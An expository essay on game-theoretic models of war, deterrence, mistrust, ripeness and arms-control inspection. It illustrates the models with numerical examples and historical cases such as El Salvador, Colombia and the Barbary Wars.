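If the troops know only the odds with which each general chooses, the game may have no equilibrium. With two troops on each side, this happens when the attackers' limit is at least one half but below two thirds. The defender then cannot guarantee that the attackers will refuse, and the attacking general cannot safely ignore the possibility, so each may keep changing its plan in response to the other. These results are theoretical and assume that every attacker tolerates the same risk.

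### When each side fears the other's fear

So far, B could make itself safer by making retaliation more damaging. *Conflict and Deterrence under Strategic Risk* (Chassang and Padro i Miquel, 2008) showed that more weapons on both sides can also undermine peace. In its model, two groups repeatedly choose between peace and attack. Let *P* be the value to each group of lasting peace, *F* of attacking first, *W* of a war in which both attack at once, and *S* of suffering a surprise attack, with *F* > *W* > *S*.

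If these values are common knowledge, peace can last whenever *P* is at least as large as *F*. More weapons make war worse even for the side that attacks first, so they always help. But suppose each group has its own slightly inaccurate estimate of what peace is worth. A group whose estimate makes it only just willing to keep the peace has to consider that the other may have seen a slightly lower figure and be about to attack. In the borderline case it gives this an even chance. With equally armed groups, peace is then secure only if it is the better choice against an opponent who is as likely to attack as not:

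P + S > F + W.

This is true even when the estimates are almost perfect. The table shows the condition at three levels of armament, with lasting peace valued at 100.

| Weapons | F | W | S | Chance of attack that makes attacking better | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light | 90 | 50 | 45 | 67% | peace |
| Intermediate | 80 | 40 | 10 | 40% | war |
| Very destructive | 20 | 15 | 10 | 94% | peace |

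At the intermediate level, neither group would attack an opponent it knew to be peaceful, since doing so is worth only 80. But a surprise attack would leave the victim so much worse off that believing one is 40 per cent likely is reason enough to strike first. At the highest level, war is so destructive that it hardly matters who starts it, so the motive for striking first almost disappears.

Chassang and Padro i Miquel suggest that this may explain why nuclear weapons seem to have kept the superpowers from fighting while semi-automatic weapons have fuelled civil wars in Africa. They built their model with this contrast in mind, so its fit is not an independent test. In *The Strategy and Technology of Conflict*, Baliga and Sjöström (2019) used a different bargaining model and also found that raising the cost of conflict can make it either more or less likely.

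Unequal strength can also give both sides less reason to strike first, because a much stronger group has little to fear from a surprise attack and a much weaker one has little to gain from launching one. But the weaker group still needs enough weapons to make conquest unattractive. Arming the weaker side until the two are equal could therefore start a war that would not have happened if the other side had remained stronger but restrained.

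Outside intervention has a similar double effect. A promise to send peacekeepers after some delay reduces the losses an attacker can expect, which would weaken deterrence if fear played no part. But it also limits what the victim of a surprise attack can lose. Chassang and Padro i Miquel found that such a promise helps when the victim would otherwise fall further and further behind, but may do harm when the victim could soon fight back on its own.

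The Hobbesian trap can also start an arms race, but talking may reduce the fear behind it in some cases. Baliga and Sjöström (2004), in *Arms Races and Negotiations*, found that exchanging messages that have no direct effect on either side's payoffs can bring the probability of an arms race close to zero, if the chance that an opponent would arm no matter what is small enough.

### Weapons that could also strike first

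The main objection to relying on retaliation is that a force able to retaliate may also be able to attack, and an opponent cannot tell which its owner intends. Suppose A and B have ten missiles each, and a warhead destroys the missile it is aimed at 85 per cent of the time. If each missile carries one warhead and A fires all ten, there is still an 80 per cent chance that at least one of B's missiles survives. If each missile carries three, A can aim two warheads at each of B's missiles and keep three of its own missiles in reserve, and the chance that any of B's survive drops to 20 per cent. If attacking gains A 10 and retaliation would do 40 in damage, A now expects to gain overall by attacking. B could do the same to A, so each has a reason to strike first.

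Schelling's *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (1958) examined whether such fears could multiply even when both sides reason correctly. His later *Meteors, Mischief, and War* argued that a force able to survive an attack reduces the danger of war by accident, false alarm or pre-emption. If B moved two of its missiles to submarines that A could not find, A could no longer expect to escape retaliation, and B would no longer have to fire early for fear of losing everything.

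This reply leaves B's missiles as able to attack as before. A is safe from them only if A's own deterrent can survive too, so each side benefits if the other's weapons are hard to destroy. New technology can also undo the arrangement. In the earlier example, where each weapon has a 5 per cent chance of surviving, a defence that stopped half of the survivors would raise the number B needs from six to twelve. B might build the extra weapons, and A might see them as preparation for an attack.

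Two cases support the objection. The United States kept its Pacific Fleet in Hawaii from 1940 partly to deter Japan, and Japan attacked it by surprise in December 1941. In June 1967 Israel destroyed most of Egypt's air force on the ground within hours. In both cases, the attacker hoped that a single strike would remove much of its opponent's ability to respond.

The strongest evidence that a surviving ability to retaliate prevents war is that the United States and the Soviet Union, which both put part of their nuclear arsenals on submarines, never fought a major war against each other. In November 1979, American warning computers showed a large Soviet attack because someone had loaded a training tape. Officers checked other sensors, and the United States did not retaliate. A government confident that some of its weapons would survive an attack has more time for such checks. But the two countries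 also avoided a major war in the 1950s, when American bombers were kept at a few known bases, so hard-to-find weapons can't be the whole explanation.

Even a force that is certain to survive may not deter a limited attack. Egypt and Syria attacked Israel in 1973, although many observers believed by then that Israel had nuclear weapons. They fought mainly over land that Israel had occupied in 1967. A party may be almost certain to retaliate if its existence is at stake, but much less willing to do so over limited territory.

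## A shared belief that fighting costs more than it gains

Two parties can each be sure that they would lose more than they gained from a war and still fight, as in the Hobbesian trap. A halt based on the losses from fighting requires each party to believe that it would lose more than it gained by fighting, and that the other party agrees and will act accordingly.

### How much suspicion a halt can survive

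Game theorists study this problem with the assurance game, also called the stag hunt, after Rousseau's story of two hunters who can catch a stag only if both go after it. Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2024) apply it to conflict in *Mistrust, misperception, and misunderstanding*. Each party gets 1 if both stay peaceful and 0 if both attack. A party that attacks a peaceful opponent gets *g*, and its victim gets −*l*. Staying peaceful is the best reply to a peaceful opponent because *g* is less than 1, and attacking is the best reply to an attack because *l* is positive.

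A does not know B's type. B may be peaceful, with the payoffs above, or hostile, in which case it attacks whatever A does. Let μ be the probability that A gives to B being hostile, and suppose that a peaceful B would stay peaceful. Staying peaceful is then worth (1 − μ) − μ*l* to A, and attacking is worth (1 − μ)*g*. A stays peaceful only if

μ ≤ (1 − g) / (1 − g + l).

With *g* = 0.5 and *l* = 2, the threshold is 20 per cent. If A thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that B is hostile, peace is worth 0.7 to A and attacking is worth 0.45. At 25 per cent, peace is worth only 0.25 and attacking is worth 0.375, so A attacks, although it would much rather have peace and thinks B probably would too. The threshold depends heavily on how badly a surprise attack would hurt A. If *l* were 0.5 instead of 2, the threshold would be 50 per cent.

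Trust on one side is not enough to prevent fighting. Suppose B is certain that A is peaceful, but knows that A sees a 25 per cent chance that B is hostile. A will attack out of fear, and B will expect this and attack too.

Low suspicions on both sides do not guarantee peace either. If each party expects the other to attack, whatever the reason, attacking is still its best reply. Below the threshold, peace and war are both equilibria, and the payoffs do not determine which one the parties will reach.

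### What each party thinks the other believes

The argument so far assumes that each party knows how suspicious the other is, but in practice it may have to guess. Suppose A thinks B is only 5 per cent likely to be hostile, but also thinks there is a one in four chance that a peaceful B suspects A enough to attack. A then puts the chance of an attack at 29 per cent (5 per cent plus a quarter of the remaining 95) and strikes first. Even if B has very little suspicion of A, A's mistake about B's beliefs is enough to start the war.

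Two parties mutually believe that war is not worth fighting if each believes it. It is common knowledge if each also knows that the other knows it, knows that the other knows this, and so on without end. Messages can add many of these layers of knowledge, but Rubinstein (1989) showed in *The Electronic Mail Game* that even a very large number of layers may not have the same effect as common knowledge.

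The payoffs used above can illustrate his argument. Suppose in two cases out of three, peace is impossible and each party does best by fighting, whatever the other does. In the remaining case, the parties face the assurance game. Only A learns which case they are in. If peace is possible, A's computer sends B a message, B's computer confirms it, A's computer confirms the confirmation, and the exchange continues until a message gets lost. Each message has a 1 per cent chance of getting lost, so the exchange averages 100 messages.

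If B receives nothing, it is more than 99 per cent sure that peace is impossible, so it fights. If A has sent one message and received no confirmation, either its message or B's reply got lost. The first is slightly more likely, because B could reply only if A's message arrived. A therefore thinks it slightly more likely than not that B heard nothing and will fight. A can tolerate only a 20 per cent risk of that, so it fights too. If B has received one message but no answer to its reply, it reasons the same way about A. The same reasoning applies however many messages arrive, so the parties fight even after exchanging hundreds that all confirm peace is possible.

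Automatic confirmations cause the problem because the one that fails to arrive always gives the party expecting it a reason for doubt. If A could send only one message and expected no answer, it would be 99 per cent sure that B had received it, and B would know that A meant to stop. Both could then stay peaceful whenever the message got through. *Coordination in an email game without "almost common knowledge"* (2003) shows that a mediator who informs both parties in the same way can also solve the problem, as long as messages rarely fail. With these payoffs, a party that hears from the mediator can stop if the chance that the other's message was lost is below 20 per cent. A public meeting works even better because each party sees that the other is present, although *Faulty Communication* found that Rubinstein's result can still hold among more than two players who meet in public but never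 all together.

Real negotiators are very unlikely to follow this reasoning through a hundred steps, and each would probably expect the other to stop early too. The result also disappears if the parties can tolerate a risk of slightly more than one half, the same threshold Chassang and Padro i Miquel found for groups with slightly inaccurate estimates. The email game is therefore better evidence that private assurances can be fragile than that they must fail.

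### Stalemates that hurt both sides

The political scientist William Zartman calls a moment ripe when warring parties come to share a belief that fighting is not worthwhile. In *Ripeness*, Zartman (2000) argues that both parties must see themselves in a "mutually hurting stalemate", a deadlock that is painful to each and that neither can escape by escalating to victory. They need not suffer equally or for the same reasons. Both must also see a way out, meaning they sense that a negotiated solution is possible and that the other side is willing to look for one. Zartman regards these perceptions as necessary but not sufficient for serious negotiations to begin.

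El Salvador's civil war is a good example. In November 1989 the rebels of the Farabundo Martí National Liberation Front launched their largest offensive and entered the main cities, including the capital, but failed to bring down the government. According to Alvaro de Soto, who mediated for the United Nations, the rebels learned that they could not start a popular uprising, while the country's elites learned that the army could neither protect them nor crush the rebels. The offensive may have convinced both sides where private messages would not have, because each side watched the fighting and knew that the other was watching too.

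According to the American mediator Chester Crocker, clashes between South African and Cuban forces in Angola in 1987 and 1988 ended in a draw that made talks possible. Talks can also begin without heavy losses. Zartman argues that South Africa's negotiations of 1990 to 1994 began because both sides saw a catastrophe coming.

The assurance game suggests that making war more painful may not be enough to make restraint safer. If mutual conflict pays both sides −1 instead of 0, the suspicion each can tolerate rises from 20 to 33 per cent. But if a party caught off guard would also lose 1 more than before, the threshold stays at 20 per cent. The added pain makes restraint safer only if it narrows the difference between what a party loses by fighting back and what it loses by being caught unprepared.

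Zartman compares the stalemate to chicken, a game in which mutual conflict is the worst outcome for both parties. But in chicken a party still does best by attacking an opponent that gives way, so a stalemate of this kind could bring the parties into talks without meeting the holding condition. In *Ripeness revisited*, Zartman (2007) partly addresses this by adding that the negotiators must turn the way out into a "mutually enticing opportunity". In his terms, the stalemate pushes the parties into talks and the prospect of a better future pulls them towards an agreement.

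Critics say the theory is circular, since analysts can always call a moment ripe once talks have succeeded. Zartman replies that observers can look for signs of ripeness in advance. One sign is that leaders say the conflict has reached an impasse and they cannot bear further escalation, and casualty figures and costs support what they say. Another is that leaders say a deal with the other side is possible. In *Timing Mediation Initiatives*, Zartman and de Soto turned the idea into steps for mediators, who should first check whether a stalemate exists and then find out how the parties see it.

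This answers the charge of circularity in principle, but the signs are hard to read because leaders have reason to hide their suffering. Admitting it encourages their opponents to hold out for more. In June 1991 the American secretary of state, James Baker, visited Belgrade and concluded that the parties did not yet feel enough urgency for serious talks about Yugoslavia's future. Richard Holbrooke, who later negotiated the end of the Bosnian war, called this "a crucial misreading". Much of the supporting testimony comes from mediators looking back on their own successes. Analysts could test the theory more rigorously by rating many conflicts for ripeness without knowing how they ended. Zartman accepts that the theory cannot predict when a ripe moment will come.

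He also accepts that pain sometimes hardens resistance. While Iran held American hostages from 1979 to 1981, the United States expected pressure to produce negotiations, but the pressure gave Iran's leaders more reason to hold out. Outsiders who use force to create a stalemate may also endanger civilians. *Muscular Mediation and Ripeness Theory* includes among the conditions unfavorable to such coercion a party under pressure that can step up violence against the other side's civilians and a mediator with too few troops to stop it.

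### When a peaceful act looks like an attack

Even if both parties believe that war does not pay, one may misread the other's actions. Acemoglu and Wolitzky call this misperception and distinguish it from misunderstanding, which is uncertainty about what the opponent has observed. In each round of their repeated model, one party acts and the other responds to what it sees, and the parties take turns going first. An attack always looks like an attack, but a peaceful act also looks like one with probability π. For simplicity, each party cares only about the current round.

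Taking turns makes peace easier if errors are rare. A party that opens with an attack gains nothing from it, because the other sees the attack and fights back. The opening party therefore stays peaceful as long as the chance that its opponent is hostile is below

1 − l / ((1 − π)(1 + l)).

With *l* = 2 and a 5 per cent chance of error, the threshold is 30 per cent instead of 20. Below this threshold, war also no longer starts just because each party expects the other to fight, since the party that moves first knows that a peaceful opponent will probably see its restraint and return it.

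Suppose both parties are peaceful and each initially puts the chance that the other is hostile at 10 per cent. A opens peacefully, but B mistakes this for an attack. By Bayes' rule, B's suspicion rises to 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.05), or 69 per cent. B responds with force and opens the next round with an attack. What happens next depends on whether A knows about B's error.

If A does know, the damage is temporary. A understands why B is attacking, so it learns nothing new about B and its suspicion stays at 10 per cent. On its next turn A acts peacefully, and there is a 95 per cent chance that B sees the act correctly. If B does, it knows for certain that A is not hostile, because a hostile party never appears peaceful in this model. Acemoglu and Wolitzky prove that two peaceful parties who can see each other's errors eventually settle into peace with probability 1.

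If A does not know, it sees only that B has attacked. B may be hostile, B may have misread A's first act, or A may be misreading a peaceful act by B. A puts the chance that B is hostile at 53 per cent, which is above the 30 per cent threshold, so it opens the third round with an attack. B already expected this, so the attack does not change B's beliefs. From then on both types of party would attack, so neither side can learn what the other wants from its behaviour, and the war lasts for ever. In Fearon's model, by contrast, fighting gradually exposed weak rebels.

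In this example, one peaceful pair in twenty falls into the trap at its first meeting. Later errors do less harm, because if B reads A's first act correctly, it knows that A is peaceful and can keep offering peace even after A misreads something.

Private errors seem the more realistic case. When Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan in 2022, most Americans thought the visit was consistent with the status quo, while China saw it as a significant escalation. Acemoglu and Wolitzky also cite research by Stefano DellaVigna and colleagues on Croatian villages that picked up Serbian radio meant for Serbian listeners. Villages with reception voted more for extreme Croatian nationalist parties and had more anti-Serbian graffiti. The finding supports the idea that a signal meant for someone else can raise suspicion, though it does not test whether the suspicion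 becomes permanent.

Acemoglu and Wolitzky suggest that helping countries recognise each other's misperceptions may be one of the most valuable things international organisations do. If B could tell A that it had seen an attack, A would know to try again. But a hostile B could make the same claim after every round as an excuse to keep attacking, so the parties may need an independent record of what each side saw.

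### Why rarer errors can mean longer conflicts

In the model in *Cycles of Conflict* (Acemoglu and Wolitzky, 2014), war cannot be permanent if each generation knows only how the other side last behaved towards it, and not when or why the conflict began. A generation that sees an attack has to consider that a misreading in any earlier round could have started the fighting. The longer the two sides have been meeting, the more chances there have been for such a misreading, and the weaker the attack is as evidence that the other side is hostile.

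In the example, seeing an attack after one round raises suspicion to 69 per cent. After two rounds it raises suspicion only to 53 per cent, and after three, four and five rounds to 44, 37 and 33 per cent. After six rounds the figure is just below the 30 per cent threshold, so the next generation offers peace whatever it has seen. If the other side is peaceful and reads the offer correctly, the fighting stops. The next misreading restarts the fighting, which lasts until the next offer, six rounds after the previous one.

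When errors are rarer, parties wait longer before trying peace. If peaceful acts look like attacks only 1 per cent of the time, a single hostile signal raises suspicion to 92 per cent, because an innocent explanation is so unlikely. A party then waits 26 rounds before a mistake seems plausible enough to risk peace. The table shows results for two peaceful parties who start with a 10 per cent suspicion of each other. A round counts as conflict if either party attacks.

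| Chance of misreading a peaceful act | Suspicion after one hostile signal | Rounds between peace offers | Average length of a conflict | Share of rounds in conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 53% | 4 | 2.6 rounds | 23% |
| 5% | 69% | 6 | 3.6 rounds | 16% |
| 1% | 92% | 26 | 14 rounds | 12% |
| 0.1% | 99% | 253 | 132 rounds | 12% |

Better observation prevents many conflicts from starting, but those that do start last longer, and the two effects nearly cancel out. The parties in this example spend almost 12 per cent of the time fighting, however rare errors become. Using models with a single encounter, Kydd had concluded that tragic wars between peaceful parties should be a small share of all conflicts, especially as information improves. Acemoglu and Wolitzky show that this need not hold when parties meet repeatedly and remember little.

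Reducing the initial suspicion helps much more than reducing errors. If suspicion falls from 10 to 2 per cent and errors stay at 1 per cent, the parties retry peace every five rounds and spend about 3 per cent of the time fighting. Conflict vanishes only if errors and initial suspicion both approach zero. A mediator who improves surveillance without reducing mistrust may therefore achieve less than expected.

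The timetable is exact only because the model assumes that everyone can count the rounds. When Acemoglu and Wolitzky dropped that assumption, parties that had seen an attack chose at random whether to offer peace, and the cycles became irregular. The model also assumes that parties are short-sighted. A party that cared about later rounds might offer peace sooner, because it would benefit from success for many rounds.

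Colombia is the model's main historical example. Liberals and Conservatives fought civil wars in 1851, 1854, 1859–63, 1876, 1884–85, 1895 and 1899–1902, and again from 1948 in the period known as La Violencia. Hard-liners such as the Conservative Laureano Gómez led the way to a power-sharing agreement in 1957, which suggests that the two sides did not make peace because their aims had softened. But the Conservatives had feared in the 1940s that the Liberals would soon be popular enough to shut them out of power for good. Sharing power would help to solve this commitment problem even if neither side had misread the other. The stop-and-start pattern of the wars fits the model but does not rule out this explanation.

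### Gestures of reassurance

A party that does not want to wait for suspicion to fade can try to prove that it is peaceful. In Kydd's reassurance game, as summarised by Acemoglu and Wolitzky, the parties play the assurance game twice. If hostile parties attack at every opportunity, they reveal themselves in the first round. A peaceful party that begins peacefully therefore risks one betrayal for the chance of two rounds of peace. With *g* = 0.5 and *l* = 2, it will take that risk if its suspicion is no higher than 43 per cent, which is more than twice the limit for a single round.

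But a cunning opponent might hold back in the first round and attack in the second. Suppose each party thinks there is a 25 per cent chance that the other is hostile, and that a hostile party gets 1.5 from attacking a peaceful one but otherwise has the same payoffs as a peaceful party. If the stakes are equal in both rounds, a hostile party can expect 1.375 from pretending to be peaceful at first and 1.125 from attacking at once, so it pretends. If the first-round stakes are twice as high, it can expect 1.625 from pretending and 2.25 from attacking at once, so it attacks and reveals that it is hostile. A peaceful party is still willing to start peacefully, because it can expect 1.25 from doing so and 0.75 from attacking.

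In this example, the first round separates the types if its stakes are between about 1.3 and 6 times those of the second. A smaller gesture is too easy to fake, and a larger one is too dangerous for a peaceful party to make.

A gesture also has to be hard to misread. Acemoglu and Wolitzky give the example of Nelson Mandela at the 1995 Rugby World Cup. He wore the jersey of the South African team, which many associated with apartheid, and presented the trophy to its Afrikaner captain. In their framework, a leader like Mandela might break a cycle of conflict by looking further ahead than others, or by choosing an act that the other side is unlikely to mistake for hostility.

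*Peace Talk and Conflict Traps* (Gyarmathy and Lukyanov, 2025) adds private reassurance to the model with short memories. Before the two sides act, the one that remembers the last encounter can send the other a message, which lowers the sender's own payoff. A peaceful sender that remembers an attack chooses at random whether to send it. Hostile senders imitate peaceful ones just often enough to leave the receiver undecided, and the receiver responds peacefully just often enough to make the message worth sending. With *g* = 0.5 and *l* = 2, if the sender's suspicion is 40 per cent and the message lowers the sender's payoff by 0.3, a peaceful receiver has to respond peacefully 83 per cent of the time.

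According to Gyarmathy and Lukyanov, such messages prevent some conflicts but do not shorten those that start. In their version, a party can also mistake an attack for a peaceful act. A conflict ends only when this happens, so with a 5 per cent error rate it lasts 20 rounds on average. They also find that later generations may keep the peace for good if the public learns from a leak that a reassurance succeeded, and may never trust each other again if it learns that one failed.

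Parts of the paper's main result do not follow from the payoffs it assumes. In that result, only senders with an alarming memory send the message, yet a sender with a good memory thinks the receiver is more likely to be peaceful and so has more to gain by sending it. When sending the message lowers the sender's payoff by less than 0.24 in the example, the sender attacks after offering reassurance, and a receiver who understood this would have no reason to stay peaceful. The paper's claims about how often conflicts start therefore need a corrected solution.

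The idea about leaks does not depend on those details. It is also consistent with the finding that peaceful parties overcome errors that both can see, because different information becomes public in the two models. In Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model, A learns that B misread a peaceful act, so A has an innocent explanation for B's attack. When a failed offer leaks, later generations learn only that someone offered peace and that fighting followed. They cannot tell whether the offer was a trick or the other side misread it, so it may be safer to make a first offer in private unless both sides can find out why it failed.

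## Checking conduct instead of intent

Reassurance works only if it changes what one party believes about the other's motives, but inspectors don't need to know those motives. They check whether a party is doing something it agreed not to do, with the aim that any party considering a violation will expect to lose by it. The International Atomic Energy Agency, for example, tries to deter states from diverting nuclear material "by the risk of early detection", which *Inspection Games over Time* (Avenhaus and Krieger, 2020) treats as the main purpose of inspections. But inspectors can't be everywhere, and a party that intends to cheat will try to do so when they aren't looking.

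### The inspection game

Suppose B has agreed to keep heavy weapons out of a border zone. In any month, B gains 2 if it brings weapons in unseen and loses 8 if A catches it. A loses 1 by inspecting, but an inspection prevents damage of 5 if B is violating the agreement.

As with the raider and the two depots, neither party can afford to be predictable. Let *p* be the chance that A inspects and *q* the chance that B cheats. B is willing to randomise only if cheating is worth nothing on average, and A only if an inspection costs as much as the damage it can expect to prevent:

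2(1 − p) = 8p and 1 = 5q.

Both *p* and *q* come to 20 per cent.

If the penalty rises from 8 to 18, A needs to inspect only 10 per cent of the time to keep B indifferent, but B still cheats 20 per cent of the time. The penalty does not appear in the equation for *q*, which depends only on what inspections cost A and what they save it. If B cheated less often, A would stop inspecting, and B would then cheat more. The share of months with an undetected violation rises from 16 to 18 per cent. A still loses 1 a month on average, because the extra damage cancels out A's savings on inspections. Reducing the cost of an inspection from 1 to 0.5 would do more good, because B would then cheat only 10 per cent of the time.

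The result changes if A can commit to an inspection rate in advance. If A announces that it will inspect 21 per cent of the time and B believes it, B would lose 0.1 on average by cheating. B therefore complies, and A loses 0.21 a month instead of 1. With the larger penalty, A could announce 11 per cent and lose only 0.11, so a harsher penalty now benefits A. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) describes an inspector who can commit in this way as a leader.

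Once B complies, A will see every inspection as a waste of money and want to skip it. Von Stengel (2014), in *Recursive Inspection Games*, mentions deciding when to inspect with a roulette wheel or some other device whose odds the other side can verify. A treaty could also have lots drawn in public and set aside the money for inspections beforehand.

Von Stengel mainly studies an inspector who can make only a few visits over a longer period. Suppose A can make one visit in five months, and B sees the inspectors come and go. With the original payoffs, the visit should have a one in nine chance of falling in each of the first four months and a five in nine chance of falling in the last. The last month is more likely because an early visit leaves B free to cheat afterwards. If A commits to this schedule, B complies until the visit and cheats once it is over, so there is a 44 per cent chance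 of a violation. A would probably do better if B could never be sure that the last visit had taken place.

A can plan the best inspection schedule without knowing how many violations B intends or whether B has already cheated undetected. Von Stengel proves that this holds only if the penalty for each violation is proportional to what B would have gained from it.

### Telling accidents from occasional cheating

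The discussion so far has assumed that inspections always give the right answer. In their book, Avenhaus and Krieger treat inspection as a statistical test, which can raise a false alarm about an honest party or miss a violation by a dishonest one.

Suppose patrols stray into the border zone by accident in 5 per cent of months, and A's sensors cannot distinguish a lost patrol from a deliberate incursion. If B also sends troops in on purpose in a random 20 per cent of months, A gets an alarm in 24 per cent of months. If A initially thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that B cheats in this way, a single alarm raises that chance to 35 per cent, so B is still probably not cheating.

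A might want at most a 5 per cent chance of accusing an honest B and at most a 5 per cent chance of clearing a cheating B. To achieve this, A has to watch for 36 months and accuse B if there is an alarm in at least five of them. A has to watch for much longer if B cheats less often.

| Months in which B cheats | Months with an alarm | Months A has to watch |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 24% | 36 |
| 10% | 14.5% | about 105 |
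| 5% | 9.8% | about 330 |

Each time B halves its rate of cheating, A has to watch about three times as long. If B cheated one month in twenty, A would need about 330 months, or roughly 27 years, to get the evidence it wanted, and B would probably have changed governments several times by then. With better sensors, so that accidents set off an alarm in only 1 per cent of months, A would need about 130 months.

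A could also penalise B for every alarm without deciding whether B cheated. Suppose that in the earlier inspection game, an inspection catches a violation 90 per cent of the time and wrongly accuses an honest B 5 per cent of the time. B now risks a penalty even when it complies, so A has to inspect 23 per cent of the time to deter cheating, up from 20. Avenhaus and Okada found in *Statistical Criteria for Sequential Inspector-Leadership Games* (1992) that an inspector who announces its procedures in advance can expect compliance under reasonable assumptions, even when false alarms are possible.

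Deterrence becomes burdensome if false alarms are common. At a false alarm rate of 50 per cent, A would have to inspect 40 per cent of the time, and an honest B would lose 1.6 a month to undeserved penalties. B might reasonably prefer no agreement.

### Going back to war as a penalty

In many conflicts nobody can fine a violator, and the only penalty is to start fighting again. Edward Green and Robert Porter analysed a similar problem in 1984, for cartels whose members could see the market price but not each other's sales. A low price might mean that somebody had cheated or just that demand was weak. Firms can keep a cartel going by starting a price war whenever the price falls below a trigger level and returning to high prices after a set time.

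The same arrangement can support a ceasefire. Suppose peace is worth 3 a month to each party, fighting is worth 0, and a party can gain an extra 1 in any month by secretly cheating. Both parties see a bad signal in 5 per cent of months even if nobody cheats. The table shows how long they have to fight after each bad signal to make cheating unprofitable, if they care as much about later months as about the present one.

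| Chance of a bad signal when one party cheats | Months of fighting after each bad signal | Share of time spent fighting |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 2 | 9% |
| 10% | 10 | 33% |
| 8% | 25 | 56% |
| 6% | no length is enough | – |

When this works, neither party ever cheats, and both can work out that every bad signal was an accident. They still fight after a bad signal, because cheating would go unpunished if they ignored them. This differs from the conflict traps of Acemoglu and Wolitzky, where fighting continues because each side has come to think the other is hostile.

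*A dynamic theory of war and peace* (Yared, 2010) applies this reasoning to war. An aggressive country repeatedly demands concessions from another country, which sometimes cannot make them. The aggressive country sees only whether it gets the concession. If it doesn't, it cannot tell whether the other country was unable or unwilling to make it. Yared calls such information coarse.

The aggressive country first responds to a missed payment by demanding more, which punishes the other country without destroying anything. In a simple case, the next demand is the normal payment plus the missed one with interest. If the normal payment is 1 and each country values next year's payoffs at 90 per cent of this year's, the demand rises to 2.1 after one missed payment and 3.3 after two. Eventually the demand is so large that only the threat of war would make the other country pay. If it still doesn't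 pay, the aggressive country has to attack to keep its threats believable, even though the other country may have had no money. After a round of fighting, the aggressive country can offer peace again.

Temporary wars are possible in this model because the information is so coarse that a high chance of a short war works exactly as well as a small chance of a permanent one. The theory therefore explains how short wars can support peace, but does not predict that countries will choose them. If the aggressive country had better evidence about why a payment failed, it would do best to save permanent war for the cases that looked most like refusal, and there would be no temporary wars.

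Short wars can keep supporting peace indefinitely only if the paying country loses enough in them. If the largest possible concession is 9 a year and the weight on next year is again 0.9, the paying country has to lose more than 10 in a year of war. If it loses only 8, a run of missed payments will eventually lead to permanent war.

Yared's example is the tribute that the Barbary States of North Africa demanded from the United States for the safe passage of its ships. The Americans missed several payments, the Pacha of Tripoli asked for more, and the two sides fought from 1801 to 1805. The settlement forgave part of the debt. More missed payments led to a second war in 1815, which the United States won, ending the tribute. The sequence fits the model well, though the United States also had a stronger navy by 1815 and less reason to pay.

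Yared acknowledges that when the time comes to impose a penalty of this kind, both countries would be better off agreeing to skip the war and start afresh. If they expect to do that, the threat no longer deters anyone. In his model, permanent war is the only outcome that survives this kind of renegotiation.

### How much to forgive

Some rules respond to each act separately, without a fixed period of fighting. Tit for tat, the best known, answers restraint with restraint and an attack with an attack. But if peaceful acts sometimes look like attacks, two parties that follow it will end up fighting permanently. Generous tit for tat lets some attacks pass, choosing them at random so that the other side cannot count on forgiveness.

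To see how much forgiveness is safe, suppose that showing restraint costs a party 1 a month and is worth 4 to its opponent. Mutual restraint is then worth 3 to each, as before. Let *f* be the chance that A forgives an apparent attack, and ε the chance that it mistakes restraint for an attack. B's restraint this month costs it 1 and raises the chance of A's restraint next month by (1 − ε)(1 − *f*). For a patient B, restraint pays as long as

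f ≤ 1 − 1 / (4(1 − ε)).

With no errors, A can forgive up to 75 per cent of attacks. The limit falls to 74 per cent with a 5 per cent error rate and to 69 per cent with a 20 per cent error rate, because B's good behaviour goes unnoticed more often. The table uses an error rate of 5 per cent.

| Attacks forgiven | Months in which each party shows restraint | Monthly payoff if both follow the rule | Monthly payoff to an opponent that always attacks |
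|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0 | 0 |
| 10% | 69% | 2.1 | 0.4 |
| 33% | 91% | 2.7 | 1.3 |
| 50% | 95% | 2.9 | 2.0 |
| 70% | 98% | 2.9 | 2.8 |
| 80% | 99% | 3.0 | 3.2 |

Forgiving a third of attacks restores most of the peace, and forgiving much more adds little. If a side forgives more than 74 per cent of attacks, a cheat does better by attacking every month than by keeping the peace.

Below the limit, A does not have to decide whether an attack was deliberate. If A forgives half of all attacks, B gains 1 from each attack and loses 1.9 the following month, so attacking leaves B worse off even if it attacks too rarely for a statistical test to detect. But the limit depends on how much B cares about the future. If B counts next month's payoff at half its value, that loss counts as 0.95, which is less than the gain, so B attacks. A cannot observe how patient B is, so it seems wise for A to stay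 well below the limit.

Retaliation also hurts the party that carries it out. If B follows the same rule, A too gains 1 by hitting back and loses 1.9 a month later. A would do better to forgive everything, but B could exploit that if it found out. Like the threat of a short war, the rule depends on A doing something it would rather not do when the time comes. Standing orders or a public commitment might help A follow through.

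### Why agreements with inspection are rare

All these methods work better when the parties can see more of each other's conduct. With good enough monitoring, a party can respond to any violation at once and doesn't need to care what the other side wants. Yet few arms agreements include inspections. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that this is mainly because inspectors who learn enough to detect cheating may also learn enough to help an attacker.

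Suppose A needs at least a 20 per cent chance of detecting violations to deter B, and its satellites alone give it only a 10 per cent chance. Inspectors can raise that to 20 or more, but they also find out where B's forces are. Peace is worth 60 to A, and an attack is worth 50 without the inspectors' information. If every extra percentage point of detection makes an attack worth 0.8 more, A will keep the peace as long as detection stays below 22.5 per cent. Both sides are then safe only in the narrow range from 20 to 22.5 per cent. If every point adds 2 instead, A will attack once detection passes 15 per cent, so no level of inspection keeps both sides safe.

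In Coe and Vaynman's model, countries agree to limit their arms without inspections if spies and satellites can detect cheating well enough. Otherwise, they need inspections that reveal little beyond whether a country is complying. If inspections revealed only that, a deal would always be possible, however strong the temptation to cheat. With perfect monitoring, a country would learn of any cheating immediately and be no worse off than without a deal, and while the deal lasted, both sides would save the cost of an arms race.

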